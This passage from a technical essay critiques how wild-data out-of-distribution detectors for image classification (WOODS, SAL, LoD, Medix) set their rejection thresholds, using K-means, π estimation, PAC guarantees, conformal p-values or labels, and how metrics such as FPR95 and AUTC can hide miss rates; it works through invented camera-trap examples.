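The derivation follows Yue and Jha. Let u = θᵀx, where x comes from the class around v. The loss is log(1 + e^(−u)) < e^(−u) with a correct label and log(1 + e^u) ≥ 1 − e^(−u) with a wrong one. Subtracting the two and averaging over the scatter gives the bound.

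The lower bound on the gap is useful only if it is positive, which requires θᵀv to exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The lemma doesn't guarantee that. In the proof by Liu, Razavian and colleagues, the early phase ends when θᵀv reaches 0.1, which is 0.2 on the scale of Proposition 1. The bound is then at most 1 − 2e^(−0.2), or about −0.64, which doesn't rule out outliers having the higher losses.

A simpler argument does work in this setting. The difference between log(1 + e^u) and log(1 + e^(−u)) is u, so until the classifier starts to memorise individual points, the expected loss gap is θᵀv. This is positive as soon as the classifier has learned anything about the right direction. But at the end of the guaranteed phase the gap is only about 0.2, with average losses of roughly 0.8 and 0.6.

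Neither argument shows that K-means can separate individual images, because two groups can have different averages and still overlap heavily. The simplified problem also has wrong labels spread evenly over both classes, whereas in LoD every wild ID image is mislabelled and no labelled ID image or outlier is. The theory makes a gap plausible, but the contradiction between labelled and wild elephants is a more direct reason to expect one.

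### K-means chooses a threshold from the data

Geng and colleagues write that K-means can filter the outliers "without requiring thresholds any longer". The team doesn't have to choose a number, but the filter still has a cut-off.

K-means begins with two provisional centres. It assigns each value to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of the values assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. LoD applies it to a single number per image, so the midpoint between the two final centres separates the two groups and serves as the filtering threshold. Six invented averages show how this threshold depends on the batch.

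| Photograph | Status | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | OOD | 0.05 |
| Zebra | OOD | 0.10 |
| Rhino at dusk | ID | 0.50 |
| Cheetah | OOD | 0.60 |
| Elephant | ID | 0.75 |
| Buffalo | ID | 0.80 |

K-means puts the giraffe and the zebra in one group, with a mean of 0.075, and the other four in a group with a mean of 0.66. The threshold is 0.37, so the filter finds two of the three outliers and marks no ID images. If the giraffe and the zebra were missing from the data and the other losses stayed the same, the best split of the remaining four would have centres at 0.55 and 0.775, which would raise the threshold to 0.66. The filter would then find the cheetah, but it would also mark the rhino, which is an ID image.

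This dependence on the data is an advantage under ideal conditions. If nearly all wild images are either clear ID images or clear outliers, the centres sit at the ideal losses and the threshold is halfway between them. The last column of the table below gives the probability that a wild image exactly at the threshold is an outlier.

| π | Ideal loss of clear ID images | Threshold | Probability of an outlier at the threshold |
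|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 77% |

If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best threshold would be where this probability is 50%. So the midpoint is a little strict but reasonable at every outlier share, and finding it doesn't require knowing π. This is the best case for LoD's claim, and the midpoint improves on a cut-off that always marks 5% of ID images.

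### Rare outliers and unequal groups

The midpoint is only as good as the centres, and K-means finds poor centres when one group is much smaller than the other. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains why. With two clusters of sizes N₁ and N₂ and means μ₁ and μ₂, minimising the spread within the clusters is the same as maximising

N₁ · N₂ · (μ₁ − μ₂)²

The product N₁N₂ is largest when the clusters are equal in size. Splitting a large group in half can therefore score better than separating it from a small one, a tendency known as the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes the same problem, in which the centre of the smaller cluster moves into the larger one. According to *Clustering* (2018), K-means may split a dense group of points and put part of it in a cluster with distant points.

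The normal distributions used earlier, with mean scores of 0 for ID images and 3 for outliers, show how much this could matter. LoD's losses run in the opposite direction, but reversing the scale doesn't affect K-means. The best cut-off again assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful.

| π | Best cut-off | K-means cut-off | ID images marked | Outliers missed | Purity of the candidates |
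|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 2.26 | 1% | 23% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 7% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 2.23 | 0.74 | 23% | 1% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 0.06 | 48% | 0.2% | 2% |

The K-means cut-off is exactly right when the two groups are equal in size. As outliers become rarer, the best cut-off moves away from the ID images, but the K-means cut-off moves into the middle of them. At π = 0.1, the conventional 95% rule would give a purity of about 67%, twice that of K-means.

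Better separation helps a lot when the outlier share is moderate. With the two means six standard deviations apart instead of three, K-means makes almost no errors at π = 0.1. At π = 0.01, it still marks about 44% of the ID images as outliers, although a cut halfway between the means would sort nearly every image correctly. The means would have to be roughly nine standard deviations apart before the correct split scored higher in He's formula.

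If π is zero, K-means still returns two groups. With normally distributed losses, it would divide the ID images in half, so a batch of 10,000 photographs from a month when only the Big Five appeared would yield about 5,000 candidates. Other loss distributions can yield fewer. When Yue and Jha ran CTRL on CIFAR-10 without adding any wrong labels, it marked only about 2% of the images as mislabelled. But CTRL chooses among several ways of clustering, partly by how well separated the clusters are, and LoD has no such check. A team using LoD could at least plot the average losses to see whether they form two peaks.

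Average losses may not form two distinct peaks, even when outliers are present. Yue and Jha note that when fewer than about 20% of labels are wrong, the losses look more like one long tail with a much smaller one overlapping it. They make this point about O2U-Net, an earlier method that ranks images by average loss and needs the user to enter the share of wrong labels. In LoD, most wild labels are wrong and the small group has the correct ones, but the difficulty is similar at π = 0.1. The user would have to enter 1 − π as the share of wrong labels, which the team doesn't know.

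Unequal spread also matters. He shows that K-means amounts to fitting normal distributions that all have the same spread, with each point belonging entirely to one of them. Geng and colleagues report that the losses of wild ID images fluctuate more than those of outliers. Averaging over epochs smooths each image's fluctuations but leaves the differences between images. Suppose outliers have average losses around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and ID images have losses around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A cut halfway between the means, at 0.425, would mark about 10% of the ID images as outliers. A cut at 0.25 would mark about 2% and still catch nearly every outlier.

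It is hard to tell how much any of this affects LoD in practice, because Geng and colleagues don't report how many ID images their filter marks or how many outliers it misses. The lowest outlier share they test is 0.1, and the finished detector performs very well there. This may be because the losses are well separated on those benchmarks, or because the second stage tolerates impure candidates, as SAL's does. In either case, the filter could still fail at π = 0.01.

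K-means also sets only the filtering threshold. LoD's final detector uses a decision threshold of zero, like SAL's, and a team without labelled outliers still can't measure the detector's miss rate at that threshold.

### How much influence do the outliers gain?

LoD removes one likely cause of model bias. Its filter network, unlike SAL's, trains on the outliers and lowers its loss by learning whatever distinguishes them from the ID classes.

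Geng and colleagues go further and argue that labelled ID data and outliers "jointly dominate" training. This depends on whether the loss averages the labelled and wild images separately, as in their published formula, or averages the whole batch together. At π = 0.1, with three labelled images for each wild one, the shares are as follows.

| Images | Label | Share of weight, separate averages | Share of weight, one average |
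|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ID | Correct | 50% | 75% |
| Wild ID | Wrong | 45% | 22.5% |
| Outliers | Correct | 5% | 2.5% |

With separate averages, correct labels have only a narrow majority, and outliers contribute a small part of it. With one average, correct labels clearly dominate, but nearly all of them belong to labelled ID images.

The gradient argument that Geng and colleagues give for joint dominance doesn't follow from their formula. They rewrite the loss with three separate averages, over labelled ID images, wild ID images and outliers. This raises the outliers' weight from 0.1 to 1 at π = 0.1, but they treat the result as the same loss. The rewritten loss also can't be used for training, since it requires knowing which wild images are outliers. With separate averages, the number of images in each set doesn't affect its total weight, yet they argue that labelled ID images outweigh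 the mislabelled ones because each batch contains more of them.

For the same reason, the batch ratio can't control the share of wrong labels as Geng and colleagues intend. With separate averages, wrong labels make up 47% of the total weight on ID images at π = 0.1, whatever the ratio. With a single average over the whole batch, their share would be 84% at a labelled-to-wild ratio of 1:6, 23% at 3:1 and 13% at 6:1.

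The printed algorithm refers to the formula with separate averages. But standard loss functions in machine-learning libraries usually average over all the images they receive, so code that joins the two sets before computing the loss would behave differently from the formula. The ablation on batch ratios gives a hint about which kind of averaging fits better. The table lists the FPR95s Geng and colleagues report on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.1 next to the ideal loss of a clear wild ID image under each kind of averaging.

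| Labelled : wild | Ideal ID loss, separate averages | Ideal ID loss, one average | FPR95, Places | FPR95, Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:6 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 10.50% | 8.88% |
| 1:3 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 8.21% | 8.09% |
| 1:1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.08% | 6.17% |
| 3:1 | 0.75 | 1.47 | 3.34% | 4.79% |
| 6:1 | 0.75 | 2.04 | 3.91% | 3.63% |

The results clearly improve as the labelled share rises, whereas with separate averages an ideal network would have the same losses at every ratio. With one average, the gap between ID images and outliers widens from 0.17 to 2.04, which would make filtering easier. That matches the results on Textures at every ratio and on Places up to 3:1. Geng and colleagues report the same trend on harder tests, where the outliers are small photographs from unknown classes. With four CIFAR-10 classes as ID data and ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, FPR95 falls from 8.30% at 1:6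 to 1.13% at 6:1.

This doesn't prove that the experiments used one average. At 1:6, a batch of 128 contains only about 18 labelled images for 100 classes, so the labelled average is very noisy, and a larger labelled share would help for that reason alone. The slight rise on Places at 6:1 might come from having only about two outliers in each batch, or it might be chance, since the results have no error bars. The classifier's accuracy in the Places experiment also drops slightly, from 73.06% at 1:1 to 71.38% at 6:1.

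### Longer training and larger networks

Geng and colleagues found that LoD improved steadily with longer training, whereas it should have got worse if memorisation were spoiling the filter. On Textures, FPR95 fell from 4.79% after 100 epochs to 4.02% after 300 and 3.60% after 500. When six CIFAR-10 classes were ID and the other four were outliers, it fell from 2.56% to 2.31%. They conclude that correct labels dominate throughout, which keeps the network in its early-learning phase for longer than usual.

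Larger networks, which can memorise more, did not make detection worse either. On the same CIFAR-10 test, FPR95 fell from 2.56% with a network of 2.2 million weights to 2.29% with one of 21.3 million.

Both results are reassuring, but they come from testing the finished detector rather than the filter. The published algorithm uses the same number of epochs in both stages, so the extra training may have improved the detector without changing the candidates. A larger network could also be a better detector even if its filtering is no better.

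The second stage also limits how much LoD's results can show about model bias. LoD's detector, like SAL's, has to relearn from the candidates whatever the ID classifier discarded. The similar second stages make the two methods' filters easier to compare, and LoD's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.1 is slightly lower than SAL's, at 1.63% against 1.88%. Counting the filter's errors would be more informative. Geng and colleagues mixed the wild data themselves, so they know which images are outliers and could count the errors at each batch ratio and after each number of epochs. These counts would show whether the outliers' losses separate from those of the ID images, and where K-means sets the threshold.

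## What other ways are there to set the threshold?

There are several alternatives to the 95% rule and K-means, and most need one more piece of information, such as the outlier share π, an upper limit on π, or some human labels. They also control different quantities, so a team using a method that keeps the candidate outliers pure may still not know how many outliers the finished detector misses.

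### Medix and its stopping rule

Medix removes wild inputs in rounds to bring the median wild gradient closer to the average ID gradient. It stops when a round narrows the gap by less than ε or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. This is slow because each round tries every possible removal. In *A Median Perspective on Unlabeled Data for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025), filtering about 15,000 images took 75 to 91 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

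Suppose a model has a single weight, and six wild photographs have gradients of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 2 and 3, where the last two are outliers and the average ID gradient is 0. The median is 0.2. Removing either the outlier at 3 or the ID photograph at 0.3 lowers it to 0.1, because the median doesn't depend on how far above it a value lies. Medix can tell these two photographs apart only by combining many weights, and only if the outlier is on the opposite side of the median from the ID average for more of those weights than the ID photograph is. Using the median makes the filter robust to a few extreme gradients, but it discards the information about gradient size that SAL's filter relies on.

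Like a threshold, the number of images removed per round, k, largely determines how many images the filter marks as candidates. With k = 20,000, the filter can mark 20,000 or 40,000 images, but no number in between. If the wild data held 25,000 ID images and 25,000 outliers, one round would miss at least 5,000 outliers, and two rounds would wrongly mark at least 15,000 ID images. The limit on the number of rounds also caps the number of candidates. ε is a distance between gradients, which a team can't translate into an error rate.

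Abbas and colleagues tested Medix at three settings, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and house numbers as the outliers. FPR95 was 0.16% at their preferred setting, 0.20% with ε ten times smaller, and 0.68% with k halved to 10,000. They conclude that Medix is robust to these choices. All three results are very good, but house numbers are easy outliers, and WOODS has an FPR95 of 0.17% on the same test. Medix therefore beats WOODS on this test only at the preferred setting, which took labelled outliers to find.

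The theory behind Medix covers only an ideal filter that knows how many wild inputs are ID. Apart from sampling error, it limits the share of ID inputs that this filter wrongly marks to

π / (1 − π)

This bound follows from counting alone. In a batch of 10,000 photographs with π = 0.1, the ideal filter keeps 9,000 and removes 1,000. Even if all 1,000 were ID, it would wrongly mark only 11% of the 9,000 ID photographs. A filter that removed 1,000 photographs at random would wrongly mark about 10% of the ID photographs, so the bound is not evidence that medians work.

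At π = 0.5, the share used in the main experiments, the bound on how many ID inputs the filter marks reaches 100% and so is uninformative. The matching bound on missed outliers is uninformative when π is below one third, so both bounds are useful only when π is between one third and 0.5. At π = 0.4, they allow the filter to mark up to 67% of the ID inputs and miss up to 75% of the outliers.

Direct measurements would be more useful, but the only filtering error that Abbas and colleagues report, 12.5%, comes from artificial points in two dimensions. The outliers there lie about 37 standard deviations from the centre of the nearest ID cluster, so almost any filter should find them. The paper also defines the 12.5% inconsistently, both as the share of ID points among the candidates and as the share of outliers that the filter missed.

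An experiment that replaced the median provides better evidence for it. When the researchers instead picked the candidates by low softmax confidence and left the second stage unchanged, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.16% to 35.43% for house numbers and from 8.02% to 55.54% for Textures. So Medix's filter is much better than a naive one, at least with the settings the researchers tuned.

### Estimating the outlier share

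A team that knew π could calculate the miss rate at any cut-off. Although wild data can't reveal π without a further assumption, several methods estimate it under one. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, propose Best Bin Estimation. They estimate the ID share, 1 − π, and the procedure is:

1. Train a classifier to tell labelled ID inputs from wild ones, with a high score for inputs that look labelled.
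2. Score labelled and wild inputs held out from training.
3. For each cut-off, divide the share of wild inputs above it by the share of labelled inputs above it.
4. Take the lowest ratio as the ID share, after allowing for sampling error.

The ratio at any cut-off equals

(1 − π) + π × (share of outliers above the cut-off) / (share of ID inputs above the cut-off)

The estimate of the ID share is exact if some ID inputs and no outliers score above the cut-off. Garg and colleagues call this condition a pure positive bin. It is a form of irreducibility applied to the classifier's scores.

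The allowance for sampling error matters because the purest cut-offs often leave very few inputs. Suppose a team holds out 10,000 labelled and 10,000 wild photographs, and π is 0.1. The last column adds the penalty that Best Bin Estimation uses at 90% confidence, without a factor slightly above 1.

| Cut-off | Labelled above | Wild above | Ratio | Implied π | Ratio plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
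| Low | 9,500 | 8,850 | 0.932 | 0.068 | 0.960 |
| Middle | 6,000 | 5,440 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.952 |
| High | 3,000 | 2,700 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.991 |
| Very high | 12 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 23.1 |

The lowest ratio is based on 18 photographs and is due to chance. The penalty rules it out, so the method selects the middle cut-off, which gives an estimate of 0.093 for π.

Now suppose the detector uses the low cut-off, which rejects 5% of ID photographs. It accepts 8,850 wild photographs, 300 of them outliers, so the true miss rate is 30%. With π = 0.093, the formula from WOODS gives

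(0.885 − 0.907 × 0.95) / 0.093 ≈ 25%

This estimate is reasonable but sensitive to small errors in π. The team would calculate a miss rate of 7% with π = 0.074 and 43% with π = 0.126.

An error of 0.026 is realistic. Garg and colleagues combined five CIFAR-10 classes into the known class and the other five into the unknown one, in equal shares. With a ResNet, a standard image network, Best Bin Estimation was off by 0.091 on average and a refined version by 0.026. The errors were 0.176 and 0.078 for telling dogs from cats, but only 0.011 and 0.008 for film reviews. Errors may differ when π is 0.1 instead of 0.5, but these figures give little reason to trust a miss rate calculated this way when the outliers resemble the ID classes.

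The guarantee is also one-sided. With enough data, the estimate of π won't be much too high, but it will be too low if outliers score above every usable cut-off, and an underestimate makes a detector look better than it is.

The refined version, (TED)ⁿ, also sets a filtering threshold. After some initial training, it re-estimates π in every epoch, keeps that share of the wild inputs as provisional outliers and trains on them. Much like LoD, it keeps the inputs with the lowest loss under the label "wild", but it uses the estimate of π to decide how many to keep, whereas LoD uses K-means. On the CIFAR-10 test, the final classifier was 82.7% accurate, compared with 76.9% for ordinary training on labelled against wild data, even though the ordinary method was given the true π. Re-sorting the data in every epoch also limits memorisation, because the network is no longer trained to label every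 wild elephant an outlier.

Best Bin Estimation is still used. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it to estimate the share of positives in unlabelled data, though its method would work with any other estimator.

### A threshold that limits the miss rate

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) set the threshold to limit the error a team may care about most, which is missing OOD inputs. In their example, a scientist surveying freshwater insects examines every alarm and wants the system to catch 95% of the specimens from unknown species. The method needs labelled ID data, wild data, and either π or an upper limit on it.

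When higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the algorithm uses the WOODS formula to estimate the miss rate at every possible threshold, then picks the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is within the target. A detector of any quality meets the target this way, but a poor one raises more false alarms.

With finite data, the guarantee needs some slack. Let t be the target miss rate, e the allowance for sampling error and δ the accepted chance of failure. The true miss rate is at most t + e, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the team has more than

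½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/e)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

inputs of each kind. With t, e and δ all at 0.05, the miss rate stays below 10% with 95% confidence. This takes about 7,900 labelled and 7,900 wild inputs at π = 0.5, but 315,000 of each at π = 0.1 and 35 million at π = 0.01.

The method needs far less data in practice. In simulations with 10,000 inputs of each kind and a target miss rate of 2%, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues measured average miss rates of 2.1% at π = 0.5, 2.5% at 0.1 and 6.8% at 0.01. The noise also raises the false alarm rate, which averaged 8.8% at π = 0.1, when the ideal threshold would have given 3.7%.

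If the team has only an upper limit on π, the guarantee still holds, provided that outliers tend to score at least as high as ID inputs. But a loose limit makes the detector wrongly flag many more ID inputs. The earlier normal distributions, with mean scores of 0 for ID inputs and 3 for outliers, illustrate this for a true π of 0.1, a target miss rate of 5%, and unlimited data.

| π that the team enters | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
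|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.93 | 14% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 1.36 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.2% | 47% |
| 0.20 | −1.28 | almost 0% | 90% |

With 0.11, the formula treats 1,100 of 10,000 photographs as outliers when only 1,000 are. The extra 100 look exactly like ordinary ID photographs. To miss at most 55 (5%) of the supposed outliers, the detector has to reject about half of those 100, which means it also rejects about half of all ID photographs.

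Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues saw the same effect on six standard datasets. Overestimating π by 0.002 to 0.010 raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 percentage points, but the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. So a rough guess at π is not good enough to guarantee a low miss rate, even though it was adequate for balancing the harm from misses and false alarms.

Best Bin Estimation can supply a value for π, but its estimates tend to be too low, as in the first row of the table. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues hoped for a method that guarantees a tight upper limit on π. The result by Blanchard and colleagues shows that no method can do this without some assumption about the outliers. The remaining sources for π are knowledge of the site, records from earlier seasons, and labels for a sample.

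The guarantee also requires future outliers to come from the same distribution as those in the wild data, though their share may change. So it fails if the team moves the camera to another reserve, and Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues say it makes no sense against an adversary. Detectors trained with WOODS, SAL or LoD may score the wild photographs they were trained on differently from new ones, so the team has to set the threshold with wild photographs that it kept out of training.

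Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) return to the problem in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* and point out that few experiments report detection rates directly.

### Limiting false candidates with p-values

Labelled ID data alone are enough for a different guarantee, on the purity of the candidate outliers. It uses conformal p-values, which compare a new input with ID inputs held out from training. If n is the number of held-out inputs and a high score means unfamiliar, the p-value of a new input is

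p = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

A new ID input has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. Rejecting every input with a p-value that low is therefore the 95% rule with a small correction for sample size. It has the same weakness, which is that most of the rejected inputs are ID when outliers are rare.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adapts the cut-off to the data. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of ID inputs among those it flags. The team sorts the p-values, compares the one at rank i with i × (target rate) / (number of inputs), and finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit. It flags everything up to that rank. Here are ten invented photographs with a target of 20% and 99 held-out ID photographs:

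| Rank | Photograph | Status | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giraffe | OOD | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Zebra | OOD | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Wildebeest | OOD | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Rhino at dusk | ID | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 | Cheetah | OOD | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 6–10 | Five clear Big Five photographs | ID | 0.31 to 0.93 | 0.12 to 0.20 |

The procedure flags the first four. One of these (25%) is ID. A single batch can exceed the 20% limit because that limit applies to the average across batches. If the batch contained 90 more Big Five photographs, the procedure's limits would be a tenth as large, starting at 0.002, and it would probably flag nothing.

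The p-values depend on one another because they all use the same held-out photographs, and dependence can invalidate the procedure. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that this particular dependence does not. The guarantee averages over possible held-out samples, so a team with an unlucky sample can do worse. The paper also develops p-values with stronger guarantees, and an upper limit on the false alarm rate that holds at all thresholds at once, so a team can try many thresholds on the same held-out data.

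This is an attractive filtering threshold. The table applies the procedure to the normal distributions above, again with a 20% target and unlimited data.

| π | Cut-off | ID inputs marked | Outliers missed | Purity of the candidates | Purity with the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 10.7% | 4% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 2.0% | 17% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 0.12% | 51% | 80% | 16% |

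Purity never falls below 80%, although the procedure doesn't use π. On the same distributions, the purity of K-means fell to 2%. However, the procedure misses more outliers, and the team can't tell from it how many. At π = 0.01 the team would also need at least 820 held-out ID photographs before any p-value could fall below the cut-off, and many more for a stable result.

Applying this to SAL takes some care because SAL computes its singular vector from the same wild data that it then sorts, so wild ID photographs influence the filter in a way that held-out ones don't. A team could avoid this by computing the vector on one half of the wild data and sorting the other half. Night-time elephants are a harder problem, because if the held-out photographs all show elephants in daylight, the night-time ones get small p-values and the guarantee no longer holds.

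### Rejecting outliers and likely mistakes together

The camera-trap team may want to reject a photograph for either of two reasons: it shows an unknown animal, or it shows one of the Big Five but the classifier will probably name the wrong one. Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for doing both. Let P be the classifier's largest class probability, c_in the cost of rejecting an ID input and c_out the cost of accepting an outlier. Accepting and mislabelling an ID input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. The rule rejects x when

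(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − P) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

With c_in = 0.3 and c_out = 0.1, three invented photographs come out as follows:

| Photograph | P | p_out/p_in | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 | Accept |
| Cheetah | 0.95 | 4 | 0.43 | Reject |
| Rhino at dusk | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Reject |

A threshold on P alone would reject the rhino before the cheetah, and a threshold on the ratio alone would reject them in the opposite order. The combined rule rejects both because either term can be large enough by itself.

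To apply the rule, Narasimhan and colleagues train a network on labelled and wild data to estimate p_wild/p_in, then convert this to p_out/p_in. The conversion requires π, so they estimate 1 − π by averaging p_wild/p_in over a set of "strictly inlier" images, which no outlier could resemble. They suggest using either especially typical images or a random subset of the ID data, and use the latter in their experiments.

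A random subset is risky when the classes overlap. In the earlier case A, the ratio was 0.90 for bulky grey animals (80% of the ID data) and 1.05 for spotted cats (the other 20%). Averaging over the bulky grey animals alone gives 0.90 and the correct π of 0.1. Averaging over all ID photographs gives 0.93, so the estimate of π falls to 0.07. The conversion then assigns bulky grey animals a density ratio of (0.90 − 0.93)/0.07, or −0.43, which is impossible because a density ratio cannot be negative.

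The team also has to specify how bad it is to accept an outlier and what share of all inputs it is willing to reject. The limit on rejections is easy to apply, since it only requires counting them. If rangers can check 500 of 10,000 photographs a day, the detector sends them the 500 with the highest combined score. This controls the workload but not the miss rate. On a day with 2,000 outliers, the detector accepts at least 1,500. The derivation also assumes that the team knows the ID share of the data in use, although Narasimhan and colleagues found that their estimators were robust to errors in that share.

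Narasimhan and colleagues measure performance by averaging the penalty for errors over all rejection rates, so lower is better. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, π = 0.1 and scenes from Places365 as the outliers, the version trained on wild data scored 0.199, against 0.338 for the largest softmax probability. When the outliers in the wild data were random web pictures and the test outliers were house numbers, it scored 0.289, worse than the 0.205 of a version that used only ID data. They suggest that the mismatch led to poor estimates of the density ratio.

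### Buying a few labels

Human labels can determine a filter's miss rate when unlabelled data leave it uncertain. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, and its miss rate could have been 12%, 45% or 70%. Suppose the team labels 300 photographs chosen at random from the 9,000 that the filter did not flag.

| Miss rate | Outliers among the 9,000 | Expected number among 300 labels |
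|---|---|---|
| 12% | 70 | 2 |
| 45% | 450 | 15 |
| 70% | 1,400 | 47 |

An afternoon of labelling photographs would distinguish these cases. Without labels, doing so would require a further assumption, however many photographs were available. Labels also solve the problem of the night-time elephants, because a person recognises them as elephants.

To measure misses, the team has to label photographs that the detector accepted. It can sample more heavily just below the rejection threshold, where many of the missed cheetahs are likely to be, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the miss rate. Bashari and colleagues instead label the most suspicious reference images, which is sensible for cleaning ID data.

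Labels are more useful for setting the threshold directly than for only finding an upper limit on π. At π = 0.1, the team would need about 2,400 randomly chosen labels to get a 95% upper limit of 0.11, and the method of Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues would then reject nearly half of the ID photographs in the example above. But about 240 of the labelled photographs would be outliers. The team could score these and set the threshold so that the detector misses 12 of them, which is a miss rate of 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. In the example, the false alarm rate would then be about 9%.

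When outliers are rare, finding enough of them still takes many labels. At π = 0.01, a filter that misses half of the outliers leaves 50 of them among about 9,450 accepted photographs, so labelling 300 of these at random would turn up one or two. Finding 15 would take about 2,800 labels. If new species arrive next season, the team will have to label again.

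## Which tests reveal these weaknesses, and which hide them?

The main results for WOODS, SAL, LoD and Medix are AUROC and FPR95, neither of which measures performance at a threshold that a user would deploy. Researchers could count a detector's misses at such a threshold, because they mix the wild data for their experiments themselves and so already have the labels.

AUROC needs no threshold, and FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID test images. A camera-trap team would either keep the detector's built-in threshold of zero or set one from older photographs, and both methods could reject far more or far fewer than 5% of new ID photographs. In the earlier calculation on loss weights, the miss rate at a fixed threshold ranged from 7% to 50% while AUROC and FPR95 stayed the same.

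Katz-Samuels and colleagues come closest to testing a built-in threshold. They plot WOODS's smoothed false alarm rate with the threshold at zero and show that it settles within 0.05 of its limit during training. They do not report how often the detector accepts outliers at that threshold.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two other detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data: ODIN, which adjusts the softmax score of a trained classifier, and SNGP, which adds an output layer that estimates uncertainty. They applied the same threshold to every source of outliers and chose it in two ways. In the first, they set it so that the detector rejected 5% of ID inputs. In the second, they used CIFAR-100 as validation outliers and set the threshold where the detector's miss rate on them equalled its false alarm rate.

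| Detector | How they set the threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate, Tiny ImageNet | Miss rate, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 5% of ID inputs | 5% | 4.30% | 50.92% |
| ODIN | Validation outliers | 19.56% | 0.46% | 17.00% |
| SNGP | 5% of ID inputs | 5% | 14.11% | 4.95% |
| SNGP | Validation outliers | 16.22% | 3.19% | 0.77% |

With the 5% rule, ODIN catches nearly all the Tiny ImageNet pictures but misses half of the house numbers. Setting the threshold with validation outliers cuts those misses to 17% but quadruples the false alarms, so it changes the trade-off without making ODIN a better detector. ODIN's AUROC of 89.90% on house numbers doesn't reveal either outcome.

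The miss rates under the 5% rule are FPR95s as defined here, so FPR95 can be informative when one detector is tested on several kinds of outliers. Tests on wild data usually don't do this, because researchers train a separate detector for each source of outliers.

### What AUTC measures

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose another metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), to show how sensitive a detector is to the choice of threshold. It applies to scores between 0 and 1, where a high score means unfamiliar. For every threshold t, one curve gives the share of ID inputs that score above t, which is the false alarm rate, and another gives the share of outliers that score below t, which is the miss rate. AUTC is the average of the two areas:

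AUTC = ½ (area under the false alarm curve + area under the miss curve)

It is 0 if all ID inputs score 0 and all outliers score 1. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

The paper illustrates the purpose of AUTC with two invented detectors. Both separate ID inputs from outliers perfectly, so both have an AUROC of 100%, but their AUTCs are 5% and 43%. The first detector leaves a wide gap between the two groups of scores. In the second, the groups nearly touch, so a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors.

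The formula has a simpler form. An ID input with a score of 0.3 is a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the area under its curve. The whole area is therefore the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve is 1 minus the average outlier score. This gives

AUTC = ½ (1 − (average outlier score − average ID score))

AUTC depends only on the average ID score and the average outlier score, so it can rank the worse detector higher. Suppose detector A gives every ID input 0.4 and every outlier 0.6. It makes no errors with a threshold of 0.5, but its AUTC is 40%. Detector B gives every ID input 0, 80% of the outliers 1, and the other 20% of the outliers 0. It can't catch that 20% without rejecting every ID input, yet its AUTC is better, at 10%.

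Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. This is a problem for WOODS, whose energies have no natural range. Suppose every ID input has an energy of −1 and every outlier +1. The sigmoid function turns these into 0.27 and 0.73, for an AUTC of 27%. Multiplying the energies by five first would lower AUTC to 0.7%, although the detector would make the same decisions at a threshold of zero.

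The paper lists other limits of AUTC. The metric weights misses and false alarms equally, and it favours extreme scores over scores that could serve as accurate probabilities. The paper leaves open whether wider gaps between scores make detection more robust in practice. It also recommends reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC, and that recommendation seems more useful than the metric itself.

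### Tuning on known outliers

Tuning a detector on known outliers can also make a test too easy. For WOODS, Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried two penalty multipliers and three learning rates for the penalties, and chose among them using validation images that included known outliers. In the stationary setting, these outliers came from the same source as the test outliers and made up about a fifth of that source. Abbas and colleagues also tuned Medix on known outliers.

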